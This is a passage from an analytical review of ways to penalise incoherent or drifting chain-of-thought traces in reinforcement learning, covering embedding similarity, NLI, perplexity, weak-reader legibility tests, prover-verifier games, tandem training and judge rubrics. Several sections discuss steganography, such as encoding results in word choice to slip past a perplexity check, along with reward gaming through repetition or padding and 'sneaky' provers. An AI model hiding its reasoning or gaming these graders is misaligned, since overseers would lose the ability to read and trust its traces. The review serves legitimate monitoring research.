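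The external penalty has weaknesses too. Without the internal penalty alongside it, responses shortened early in training and later grew again, because a model can lower ERD by writing more before the answer as well as by writing less after it. The external penalty also applies to checks that confirm a correct answer, which may discourage checking in general, although the accuracy figures suggest this did little harm on these benchmarks.

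### Penalising similarity or penalising difference

Zhen and colleagues lower the reward when neighbouring passages are too similar. A drift penalty made by reversing the sign of theirs would lower the reward when neighbours are too different, but it would also reward repetition, because a trace that repeated one sentence twenty times would have almost perfect similarity between neighbours.

Their own penalty has the opposite weakness, because inserting unrelated text before the first correct answer could raise both multipliers. The text could make neighbouring windows less similar, and it would shrink the share of the trace that comes after the answer. Zhen and colleagues warn against driving similarity to zero, since consecutive steps need shared context and very low similarity can indicate an abrupt jump. They chose the steep curve for this reason, so that a model gains little from reducing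 an IRD that is already moderate, but the curve doesn't penalise a trace for being disconnected.

A developer who wants to discourage both faults could set a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* and charge only for similarity *s* outside them:

cost = max(0, *L* − *s*) + max(0, *s* − *U*)

This two-sided band has to apply to each pair separately. Suppose *L* is 0.55 and *U* is 0.80, and a trace contains one near-repetition with a similarity of 0.95 and one jump with a similarity of 0.25. Their average is 0.60, which is inside the band and receives no penalty. Scored separately, the pairs receive penalties of 0.15 and 0.30.

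The limits are hard to choose. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds that come close to a band. Adjacent steps with a similarity below 0.563 count as a "thematic shift", and a step whose similarity to any earlier step is above 0.816 counts as "redundant reasoning". Both thresholds are percentiles of similarity scores from short chains written by one model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The lower one is the 10th percentile, so it marks the least similar tenth of that model's adjacent steps, whether or not those steps were incoherent. Using the 15th percentile instead would raise it to 0.712.

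Wang and colleagues also tried using these counts to choose between several answers to the same question. Picking the chain with the fewest thematic shifts was, on average, 0.41 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote over the answers, and picking the chain with the least redundancy was 0.88 points less accurate. These differences are small, and majority voting is a strong alternative, but the result gives little reason to think that chains inside the band are more often right.

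Some good reasoning also falls outside any fixed band. A proof may change vocabulary abruptly when it moves to a new case, and two lines of algebra may differ by only one symbol. The limits would have to vary with the kind of problem, and probably with the stage of the solution. If I had to use a band, I would make it wide, so that it penalised only extreme cases, and give it a low weight.

### The Alignment Score

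The Alignment Score, the main proposal of *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, relies on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two statements and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Wang and colleagues convert the three probabilities into an entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the relation:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

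They compute *H* for every pair of steps in a chain and arrange the values in a matrix. They do the same for a reference chain, then scale each set of values to sum to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence, measures how much the two sets differ. The score is 100 × (1 − divergence), so higher is better.

The reference is a worked example in the prompt, and it can solve a different problem from the model's. The score measures whether the model's steps relate to one another in a pattern similar to the reference's. In the paper's illustration, the reference is about lightning and thunder while the model explains why ice floats. A language model wrote the candidate references, another ranked them, and people checked a random 5%, although Wang and colleagues call the references human-preferred.

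The formula discards information that a coherence penalty would need. The entropy is about 0.16 whether the NLI model gives a probability of 0.98 to entailment or to contradiction, with 0.01 for each of the other two relations. A step that clearly follows produces the same matrix entry as one that clearly conflicts. Scaling the entropies discards more information, because 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 become identical to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

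Even so, the score tracks ability across models. Over eight models, the average score correlated at 0.88 with results on the MATH benchmark, 0.83 with GPQA and 0.87 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Eight models is a small sample, and stronger models tend to do better on many measures. The score's usefulness as a GRPO reward depends on how it ranks answers to the same question, which these correlations don't measure.

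The selection experiments come closer to testing this. Choosing the chain with the highest Alignment Score was on average 0.57 points more accurate than majority voting, although a single model's accuracy often varied by more than that between runs. Wang and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring chain from only those that supported the majority answer. In one set of comparisons, a language model judged this chain more coherent than the ordinary majority-vote chain 28.5% of the time and less coherent 12.0% of the time, with ties in the rest. The score therefore seems to contain some information about coherence, at least as language models judge it.

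That doesn't make it a safe reward. Selection picks from a few chains that the model wrote with no incentive to raise the score, while training changes what the model writes over many updates. A model could learn to copy the reference's pattern of certain and uncertain relations, and confident contradictions would fit that pattern just as well as valid inferences do. Like Jose's correlation between legibility and correctness, these correlations come from text written before there was any pressure to raise the measured score. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a diagnostic and warn that a high value doesn't guarantee accuracy.

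### Training towards a reference

Two studies have used similarity to a reference solution as a training signal, one in the loss and one in the reward.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkAnswer Loss*, trained small models to imitate R1. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, their loss asks the student model only for a trace similar in meaning to the teacher's, but it still requires an exact match in the answer:

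loss = α × (1 − similarity of the traces)/2 + (1 − α) × token-level loss on the answer

The weight α changes during training. On maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the exact answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 94.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A judge model's score for its traces rose from 91.2 to 96.07 out of 100. Traces were on average 19% shorter than the teacher's on a second task, rating the quality of Chinese texts.

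The headline average for the maths task rose from 85.1 to 97.7, but about three quarters of that gain came from an increase in the share of answers in the required format, from 70.3% to 99.1%. The similarity measure is also crude because it uses the student model's own table of word embeddings, which assigns each token one vector regardless of context. If the program averages these vectors, the usual way to represent a whole text, it loses word order, so "take 30 from 100" and "take 100 from 30" have the same representation.

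The proof that Yang and colleagues offer in support of their method also has a problem. It gives a lower bound on the information that the student's trace shares with the teacher's, but as printed, the bound falls as similarity rises. Minimising the loss raises similarity, so it lowers the bound. The method may still work, but only the experiments support it.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used embeddings in a GRPO reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, each with an explanation by a tutor. An embedding model with 600 million parameters compared the trained model's explanation with the tutor's:

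reward = 4 × [cos(explanation, tutor's explanation) − cos(explanation, average explanation)]

The subtraction is useful because explanations in the same dataset tend to resemble one another, so even a generic one would score well on the first term. The factor of 4 stretches the result to roughly 0 to 1. The total reward also included terms for a correct answer, the required format and a non-empty reasoning block.

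Three language models then compared explanations in pairs, and Pappone and colleagues converted the preferences into Elo ratings. The model trained with a reward based on embedding similarity reached 1554, compared with 1507 for the model trained on word overlap and 1481 for the one trained with a reward from a judge model. On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over word overlap means winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy was between 0.580 and 0.581 for all three rewards.

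This is fairly good evidence that an embedding reward can improve explanations without lowering accuracy relative to the alternatives. We can infer little from it about reasoning traces, because the similarity term applied only to the explanation written for the reader. The reasoning block could contain anything as long as it wasn't empty. Pappone and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward in ways they didn't foresee.

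Both methods need a good reference solution for every training question, whereas outcome reward does not. Comparing a trace with a reference also favours the method used in that reference, so a model that finds a better route to the answer may lose reward.

### Entailment and contradiction between steps

An NLI model can also test steps directly, without converting its probabilities to entropies. The simplest penalty is the probability that a step contradicts an earlier one. ROSCOE, a set of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2023, combines contradiction tests with embedding similarities. ReCEval, from the same year, checks whether each step follows from its premises and whether it adds information that helps reach the answer.

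*Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Alignment Score work, used two entailment tests. It recorded a "logical disconnection" when the last step contradicted the conclusion, and a "causal reversal" when the conclusion entailed the last step. The second test is unreliable because valid reasoning often runs in both directions. For example, "*x* + 3 = 7" and "*x* = 4" entail each other, so the test would count a correct piece of algebra as an error. The 2026 version dropped both tests and kept only the two based on embeddings.

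NLI models can also fail on unfamiliar text. When Frias replaced cosine similarity with an NLI model, the model separated broken instructions from faithful ones fairly well on one set of examples, scoring 0.831 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a separately written set, it scored 0.533. That set had only 40 examples, so the estimate is imprecise, but a developer should still test an entailment grader on text from another source before training against it.

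The more basic problem is that reasoning depends on combinations of steps, which may be far apart. Consider three statements about the grooming bill:

- The normal price is $100.
- The discount is $30.
- John pays $80.

Any two of these could be true together, but all three can't, so a test that compares statements in pairs should miss the contradiction. It would also rate some valid inferences as unsupported. For example, "New customers get 30% off" and "John is a new customer" together entail that John gets 30% off, but neither does alone.

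Comparing every pair of steps also becomes less reliable as traces grow. A trace of four steps has 6 pairs, while a trace of 200 steps has 19,900. If the NLI model wrongly labelled 1% of those pairs as contradictions, a flawless 200-step trace would produce about 199 false alarms. Penalising the total would therefore push the model being trained towards shorter traces, whatever their quality. Checking only neighbouring steps avoids most of these false alarms, but it misses contradictions between steps that are further apart.

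A grader could instead compare each step with everything before it. Standard NLI models can't do this for long traces, because they were trained on short passages and many accept only about 512 tokens. The AIME24 traces in Zhen and colleagues' study averaged more than 5,000 tokens even after training shortened them. Later work has moved towards language models that check each step in context. For example, a verifier by Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) tests steps for relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency. Such a grader can combine several earlier statements, but it takes more compute, and its accuracy depends on how well it can follow the reasoning.

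## Scoring a trace with a second model that must predict or follow it

A language model can grade a trace by trying to predict each token, or by reading part of the trace and trying to reach the answer, without being asked for an opinion. The two tests may give different results, since a trace that repeats one sentence is easy to predict but useless to a reader. A trace with an original idea may also be very useful even though it is hard to predict.

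### Measuring how predictable a trace is

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can score text that it didn't write. The per-token cross-entropy of a trace is the average surprise of the reference model at the tokens that appear in it:

cross-entropy = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *q*(*yₜ* | question and earlier tokens)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *yₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *q* is the probability the reference model gave that token. The logarithm is natural, so the cross-entropy is in nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the reference model has for each token.

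If we treat "The discount is $30" as four tokens and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.51 nats and the perplexity is 1.7. Replacing "discount" with "vantage", which has a probability of 0.0001, raises the cross-entropy to 2.59 nats and the perplexity to 13.3 if the other probabilities stay the same. Perplexity catches that word, which a filter for foreign characters would miss.

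KL divergence compares two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the one that appears. Suppose the model in training gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "thus" 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the model in training from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The result depends on the order of the models, and swapping them gives 0.51 nats.

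The expected cross-entropy over text that the trained model writes equals the KL divergence plus the trained model's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next token. In the example, 0.37 + 0.33 gives about 0.69 nats. A penalty on cross-entropy therefore also rewards a model for becoming more certain. A model that always chose the token the reference model rated most likely would have a very low cross-entropy, although the reference model would write more varied text.

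### A perplexity term in the loss

A commenter on an online forum suggested using a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not trained on human ratings, as the reference. Developers would compute its perplexity on the reasoning text and add that to the loss. The commenter expected this to make traces easier to understand, but not necessarily to prevent steganography, the hiding of information in ordinary-looking text. For example, a model could write "so" when an intermediate result is even and "thus" when it is odd. Both words are likely under a base model, so its perplexity would hardly change.

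To discourage this, the commenter suggested adding noise to the reasoning and removing rewards for brevity, so that the model has less incentive to pack extra meaning into a few words. Developers could also track the probabilities of synonyms during training. If the probabilities of two synonyms diverge, one of the words may have picked up a hidden meaning, although the commenter warned that this check might fail when the model's embeddings of the two words are very close. The commenter did not test these suggestions.

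Repetition is a more basic problem for the proposal. A language model can usually predict a sentence repeated from earlier in the trace, or a phrase copied from the question, with near certainty. Suppose a 20-token trace has a cross-entropy of 1 nat per token. The model then appends a copy of the whole trace, and the copied tokens average 0.05 nats. The average for the doubled trace is 0.525 nats, so the score has nearly halved even though the copy adds nothing new. Using the total instead of the average would remove the incentive to repeat, since the total rises from 20 to 21 nats, but it would also penalize every extra line of sound reasoning.

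Repetition can also hide a shift in meaning. In the grooming trace that keeps mentioning "the cost of the dog", a reference model might assign the phrase a low probability the first time, but probably not the third.

A correct idea can be penalised for being new. Suppose a proof depends on remainders after division by 7, and the reference model gives the word "remainder" a probability of 0.001 at that point. The word adds 6.9 nats to the total. "Vantage" is penalised for the same reason, and the score doesn't distinguish the useful surprise from the meaningless one. The problem should be worst where the trained model is more capable than the reference model, because a reference model that could predict every step of a solution could probably have found the solution itself.

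*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal et al., 2026) cites research that traces part of the gain from outcome reward to the tokens where a trained model differs most from its starting point. It also mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which plans its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games in an algebraic shorthand of its own. A base model would probably assign very low likelihood to such shorthand, even if an engineer could learn to read it.

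Their own measurements are more reassuring. They took problems that a trained model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and measured how well a copy of the model from before that training predicted each trace. Traces with right answers had a cross-entropy 0.0053 nats lower on average than those with wrong answers, about 4% of the typical value. A penalty on cross-entropy would therefore have slightly favoured right answers in that experiment. But these traces were all highly predictable, so the result may not hold for a model whose reasoning the reference model predicts poorly.

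### Human language as the reference

Every reference model has habits of its own. Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem in theory by defining drift as distance from human language itself:

drift(π) = average over questions *x* of KL(*H*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

*H* is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a question, and π is the model's distribution. Nobody can compute *H*, so it is treated as fixed but unknown.

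The order of the two distributions affects what counts as drift. With *H* first, the formula measures how much of human writing the model has stopped producing. If half of a model's outputs were gibberish and the other half matched human writing, its drift would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that always wrote the same clear English solution would have infinite drift, because it would give zero probability to every other solution a person might write. The usual KL penalty in GRPO puts the trained model first, so it penalizes gibberish heavily and a lack of variety much less.

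Sullivan and Koller prove in Theorem 1 that outcome reward permits unlimited drift. The reward depends only on how often the model gives the right answer, so we can take any starting model and gradually move its probability onto one fixed trace followed by the best answer. The expected reward never falls, while every other trace becomes less likely and the drift grows without limit. They use the trace that people would be least likely to write, but the same argument works for any trace, including the most ordinary one. The theorem therefore shows that outcome reward doesn't keep a model within the range of human writing, but not that the text must become hard to read.

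Theorem 2 puts a finite bound on how far a model can end up from human language after supervised fine-tuning. This training lowers the model's cross-entropy on a fixed distribution of worked solutions. The model has to keep some probability on solutions like those, because its cross-entropy would rise sharply if it stopped producing them. The distance between the worked solutions and human language is also fixed, so the model's distance from human language is bounded too. The bound could still be enormous. It also assumes that the training distribution gives every possible text some probability, whereas a real dataset is a finite sample.

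Both proofs count any sequence of models whose score never gets worse as a training run, whether or not an optimiser would follow it. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular run with outcome reward. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though their experiments don't test this.

### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

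Sullivan and Koller can't measure drift directly, so they test whether other models can follow the trace. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and give each truncated trace, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. These models must predict the original model's answer, and a prediction counts if it matches that answer, whether or not the answer was right.

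For example, a reader might be given only "He gets a 100 × 0.3 = $30 discount. So the cost is 100 − 30 =". It can compute 70 without the question, which is about a dog. Sullivan and Koller hide the question because a reader that had it could ignore the trace and solve the problem directly.

They trained three base models on GSM8K with each method, using five random seeds, for 30 runs. The reinforcement learning method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives trace legibility after training with outcome reward minus legibility after supervised fine-tuning, so a negative number means the traces were harder to follow after outcome reward.

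| Measure | Llama (1B) | Gemma (1B) | Qwen (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after outcome reward | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when sibling models read, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The differences are areas under a curve across the cut points. Sullivan and Koller don't explain how they scaled these areas, so the signs and the order of the models are easier to interpret than the sizes. Matching the checkpoints on accuracy hardly changed the results, so it's unlikely that the differences arose simply because weaker models wrote worse traces.

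The Qwen result fits the explanation that drift comes from learning new behaviour. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of writing more questions, whereas Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had much more to learn.

In the last row of the table, the readers are other runs of the same model, trained in the same way from different seeds. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained with outcome reward were worse at following one another's traces than runs trained on worked solutions. The outcome-reward runs seem to have diverged from one another, so a developer can't assume that another run of the same model will make a good grader.

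The traces in these experiments were much less strange than the strangest text from frontier models, and none of the readers had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Familiarity could also explain some of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy GSM8K's worked solutions, and the readers had probably been trained on many solutions in that style, so they may have continued traces in that style more easily for reasons unrelated to drift.

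As a semantic penalty, the test would miss some faults. In the "cost of the dog" trace, a reader given "$100 − $30" can predict 70 regardless of the labels, so the trace would probably pass. The test is more likely to catch the false equation from the jewels problem, 2 − 25 = 23, because a reader that does the subtraction gets −23. A model could also get a nearly perfect score by stating its answer in the first sentence.

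### Letting a weaker model finish the work

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes a similar test in which the reader sees the question and must reach the correct answer. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, GPQA science questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They gave longer and longer portions of each trace to two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and a small Llama, which could write up to 1,024 tokens of their own before answering.

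The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the portions. A second score measures how evenly the points where the weak models first succeed are spread along the trace, so a trace that reveals the answer at the start scores badly. To keep the comparison fair, it includes only problems that all 12 reasoning models solved.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th on transfer utility. Across all 12, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions, ranking third and fourth on accuracy and first and third on transfer utility. Both wrote long traces, and length had a correlation of 0.68 with transfer utility, so a penalty on length could remove steps that a weaker reader needs. The ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers adjusted for length,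 and when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared.

Transfer utility also predicted how well a weak model could spot wrong answers, but only in some subjects. The researchers inserted errors into traces and asked Phi-3-Mini to judge each trace. On maths, it raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility, and the correlation between transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were really wrong was 0.90. On the logic puzzles, it also raised fewer false alarms but caught no more of the errors. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that checking science requires facts that a weak model doesn't have, however well the trace is written. No people read the traces, each correlation is based on about a dozen models, and none of the correlations shows that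 training for transfer would improve monitoring.

In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), readers given a partial trace often did better when they could continue reasoning than when they had to answer at once. On AIME competition problems and ZebraLogic puzzles, readers that had to answer immediately did poorly until they had seen most of the trace. On the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, readers that could reason freely did well with no trace at all. A grader should therefore subtract the score the reader gets without the trace, so that the trace doesn't get credit for answers the reader could reach without it.

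Scoring a trace by whether a second model can follow it has an advantage over using perplexity as a semantic penalty. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters improved quickly on AIME problems when it received parts of traces from much larger models. The small model would have been unlikely to produce the key steps itself, so a perplexity score would penalize them, but it could use them when they were provided.

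*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses the test as a training reward. During reinforcement learning, the method cuts each trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to a second model, the receiver. It then adds a transfer reward to the usual reward for correctness. The transfer reward is 1 if the receiver reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Random cuts stop the model from preparing for an interruption at one particular place.

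With one continuation per trace, this reward is noisy, since a receiver with a 60% chance of success from a given partial trace will still fail four times in ten. The choice of receiver also matters, because almost any trace will earn a reward if the receiver can solve the problem alone, and none will if it is too weak. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports that this kind of training improved the models' capabilities and learning efficiency, but that the work did not test whether the traces became more legible.

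### Training against a verifier

A cooperative reader may accept a bad argument if it is well written. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* proposes a contest in which models earn reward for persuading one another. Its author believes that correct answers are easier to argue for, so they should win even without a reward for correctness. This is optimistic, because a skilled model may also learn to argue well for wrong answers.

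Prover-verifier games are one way to train the second model. Kirchner and colleagues applied them to maths problems in 2024. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each one is correct. The prover alternates between an honest role, in which it has to write convincing correct solutions, and a "sneaky" role, in which it has to make wrong answers convincing. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats. The goal is a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the honest prover (completeness) and rejects every solution with a wrong answer, regardless of its source (soundness).

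This improved legibility but lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover in the 2024 work reached about 60% on grade-school maths, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both solver and translator, the solver reached 57.0% on a set of grade-school problems and the translator 56.9%. Their own version of the older game reached only 22.3%. They note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may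 explain much of the low score.

The translations weren't tested on people, although the outputs seemed to become shorter and more structured. Faithfulness, as the paper defines it, requires only that the translator give the same answer as the solver, so a translator could write a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. That may be enough for a user who wants a checkable solution, but it would not help an overseer who wants to know what the solver was doing, because the original trace is as hard to read as before.

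### Tandem training

In Tandem RLVR, Jiao and colleagues have the second model help write the trace. The method builds on tandem training, which was used earlier in chess and on simpler language-model tasks. It starts with two copies of one model, a junior that stays frozen and a senior that learns. They write each trace together, and at almost every new word a fair coin flip determines which of them continues. A checker scores the final answer, and GRPO updates the senior using only the tokens it wrote. If the senior starts a line of reasoning that the junior can't continue, the answer is more likely to be wrong, so the senior tends to earn less reward.

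This method is related to the coherence penalty, but it has no separate semantic penalty and no weight to choose. The developer chooses the junior and the handoff points. Jiao and colleagues decided against handoffs at the end of each sentence because the senior could keep writing by never ending a sentence. Handoffs at every token would split words. They also draw the writer again after 32 tokens without a new word, because one model could otherwise write a whole derivation in long formulas.

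They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 40,000 competition maths problems and tested it on four other collections. In the handoff test, the senior and junior alternated paragraphs. To compare tandem training with an explicit penalty, they also trained models with ordinary GRPO plus a KL penalty towards the same frozen junior. Accuracy in the table is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, and retention is handoff accuracy as a share of solo accuracy.

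| Training | Solo accuracy (%) | Handoff accuracy (%) | Retention (%) | Junior's cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at the same step as tandem | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2 | 0.114 |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.001 | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3 | 0.131 |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.1 | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0 | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8 | 0.118 |

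The tandem model lost almost no accuracy when the junior took over every other step, and alone it was about as accurate as the GRPO model. The accuracy figures have standard errors of around 2 points, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. When Jiao and colleagues compared the models problem by problem on three of the four collections, the tandem model's handoff accuracy was 1.88 points higher than GRPO's, with a *p*-value of 0.010. That test accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs.

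The weak KL penalty had almost no effect. The strong one made the senior's traces more predictable to the junior, but it lowered the senior's solo accuracy by more than 5 points, and the pair had the lowest handoff accuracy in the table. Its retention of 98.0% is high mainly because the senior's solo accuracy was already lower.

Jiao and colleagues attribute this to what each method measures. The KL penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities on text that the senior wrote alone, and the reward also comes from the senior's solo work. Neither depends on whether the junior could have finished the problem. The penalty discourages a helpful new step as much as an odd phrase if both shift the probabilities equally. Tandem training doesn't penalize an unusual step as long as the pair still reaches the right answer. This explanation is plausible, but they tried only two penalty weights,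 one 100 times the other, and a weight between them might have given a better balance.

The cross-entropy column understates how far GRPO moved the senior away from the junior, because GRPO also made the senior more certain of its words. GRPO's value of 0.129 nats means that the junior gave the senior's tokens a typical probability of about 88%, compared with about 89% for tandem training's 0.118. Stopping GRPO early gave an even lower value than tandem training, but with less accuracy. Subtracting the senior's own cross-entropy on the same text removes the effect of its certainty and leaves 0.066 nats for GRPO and 0.030 for tandem training.

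The wording also changed in a way a reader might notice. Compared with the junior, the GRPO senior used more headings, bold labels and dividing lines. The tandem senior used more phrases that connect one step to the next, and it used "This gives" about as often as the junior did, while the GRPO senior used it less. The junior's predictions improved mostly at the start of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". Steps that made sense alone were about equally predictable under both methods. A language model sorted the steps into these groups, and a simple rule based on their opening words and punctuation gave nearly the same result.

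Running two models roughly halves the speed of text generation. But tandem training reached its best checkpoint in fewer steps, so the total time was 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

Jiao and colleagues caution that success under handoff doesn't prove the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The junior may have taken in the senior's ideas, but it may also have solved part of the problem independently, the two may have divided the problem between them, or the senior may have corrected the junior's mistakes. The senior also trained with the same junior that later tested it, and both began as the same model. Jiao and colleagues propose training with a varied group of juniors, including some that match particular levels of human skill, but they say good stand-ins for human readers don't yet exist.

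## Scoring a trace with a judge or a learned reward model, and checking the grader

A developer can also ask a language model, called a judge, to score how coherent a trace is. The judge reads the trace along with a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for marking them. The developer can use the rubric to describe any fault in a trace in ordinary words, which embedding and likelihood scores don't allow. But the score is a subjective judgment, so someone has to check how reliable it is before training on it.

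### Writing the rubric

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete rubric. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each trace from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness (meaning internal consistency), utility, coherence and factuality. A coherence score of 5 means each step follows naturally from the one before, a 3 means some steps are disjointed but the trace still progresses, and a 1 means the steps come in no clear order.

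Two of their examples come from the same small model, and both reach the right answer. In one, the model finds the side of an octagon by computing a perimeter of 96 cm and dividing by 8, and the judge gives the trace 5 on every criterion. In the other, the model looks for the greatest common factor of two numbers. It settles on 4, then gets 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, and repeats the calculation before answering correctly. The judge gives this trace 2 on every criterion, which may be too harsh, since the model caught its own mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that existing measures were not designed for traces in which the model backtracks and corrects itself.

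For a training penalty, a shorter rubric with yes-or-no criteria is easier to check. The table applies an invented rubric to two invented traces for the grooming problem. The sound trace reads: "New customers get 30% off. John is a new customer, so his discount is 30% of $100, which is $30. $100 − $30 = $70. Answer: $70." The fluent but wrong trace reads: "New customers get 30% off. John is a new customer, so he pays 30% of the normal price. The normal price is $100, so he pays $30. Answer: $30."

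| Criterion | Sound trace | Fluent but wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Each term keeps one meaning | Pass | Pass |
| Every number comes from the question or an earlier line | Pass | Pass |
| Each conclusion follows from the lines before it | Pass | Fail: 30% off means paying 70% |
| The answer matches the trace's conclusion | Pass | Pass |
| Semantic cost (share of criteria failed) | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the third criterion separates the two traces. If the rubric scored only whether the steps flow smoothly, both would get full marks. The outcome reward would penalize the error here anyway, but not every bad step leads to a wrong answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a human-annotated test set in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

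The developer also has to decide what the judge sees. Without the question, it can't detect a change of topic or an invented number. Pathak and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which makes wrong conclusions easy to spot, but a judge given the answer may also mark down everything else in a trace that gets it wrong. The coherence score would then mostly repeat the correctness reward. Their marks for faithfulness, utility and coherence had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another across models and benchmarks. Supplying the answer may have contributed to this, although the faults also tend to occur together. Whatever the cause, a developer who trained on that coherence mark would be training on general quality rather than coherence specifically.

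A judge can give one verdict on the whole trace, find the first error, or mark each step. A single verdict takes the least compute, but it lowers the reward for a trace's sound steps along with the faulty one. The judge can also either score each trace on its own or choose the more coherent of two traces. Pairwise choices suit GRPO, which compares outputs within a group, and they avoid the ties that are common on a 5-point scale. But comparing every pair in a group of 16 outputs takes 120 judgments, and the most coherent trace in a bad group will still win all its comparisons.

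### Process reward models

A process reward model is a language model trained to give a numerical score to each step of a trace. A small extra layer usually produces the score directly, so the model doesn't have to generate a written evaluation. Which steps score well depends on the labels in the training data.

The early approach, which Lightman and colleagues made well known in 2023, was to have people mark each step of many maths solutions. This gives good labels but takes a lot of human time. Math-Shepherd, published soon afterwards, replaced the people with a second model, the completer, which starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. *Athena* (2025) describes two ways to turn the results into a label:

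soft label = correct continuations / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

Neither label measures coherence. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a trace for the grooming problem contains the line "Vantage, the discount is the dog." A capable completer would probably ignore it and compute $70 every time, so the line would get a soft label of 1. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma-2-9B recovered from 96.1% of the altered steps on GSM8K, so the average soft label for those steps would have been about 0.96.

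On a hard problem, a good step can get a low label because the completer can't finish the proof. The label also depends on which completer the developer uses. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that wrong steps get inflated labels when the completer corrects the error, which modern reasoning models often do. *Athena* reduces the noise by keeping only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. Even a perfectly reliable label of this kind would measure only the step's usefulness.

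Lee and Hockenmaier compare published results for reward models built on the same base model. Those trained on continuation labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on judgements of validity. In PRMBench, another benchmark they discuss, models that were good at detecting contradictions also tended to be good at detecting missing premises, so a reward model trained on human or judge verdicts about validity might transfer to coherence reasonably well. A developer can also change the label itself. For rule-based decisions, *RGDT-Bench* (2026) trains two reward models on the same responses and base model, one with labels for whether the decision was right and the other with labels for whether the response justified it completely.

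Two graders meant to measure the quality of reasoning may give scores that correlate only weakly. Pathak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between their judge and a process reward model over all traces, but 0.78 among the traces in which the models were most confident.

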